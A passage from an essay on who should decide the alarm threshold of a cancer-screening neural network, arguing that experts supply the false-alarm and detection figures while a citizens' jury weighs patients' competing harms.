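But he is right that we can know who is responsible for a choice without knowing what they should choose. We can use the map to identify who must answer for the network's threshold, but not to decide whether finding 98 cancers justifies 990 false alarms, or whether the hospital should accept several hundred more to find one of the two cancers the network still misses. Experts can supply the numbers, but they have no special authority over how to weigh one patient's fear and unnecessary biopsy against another's late diagnosis. A citizens' jury would be well suited to that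 question, particularly if it heard from patients who had been through each.
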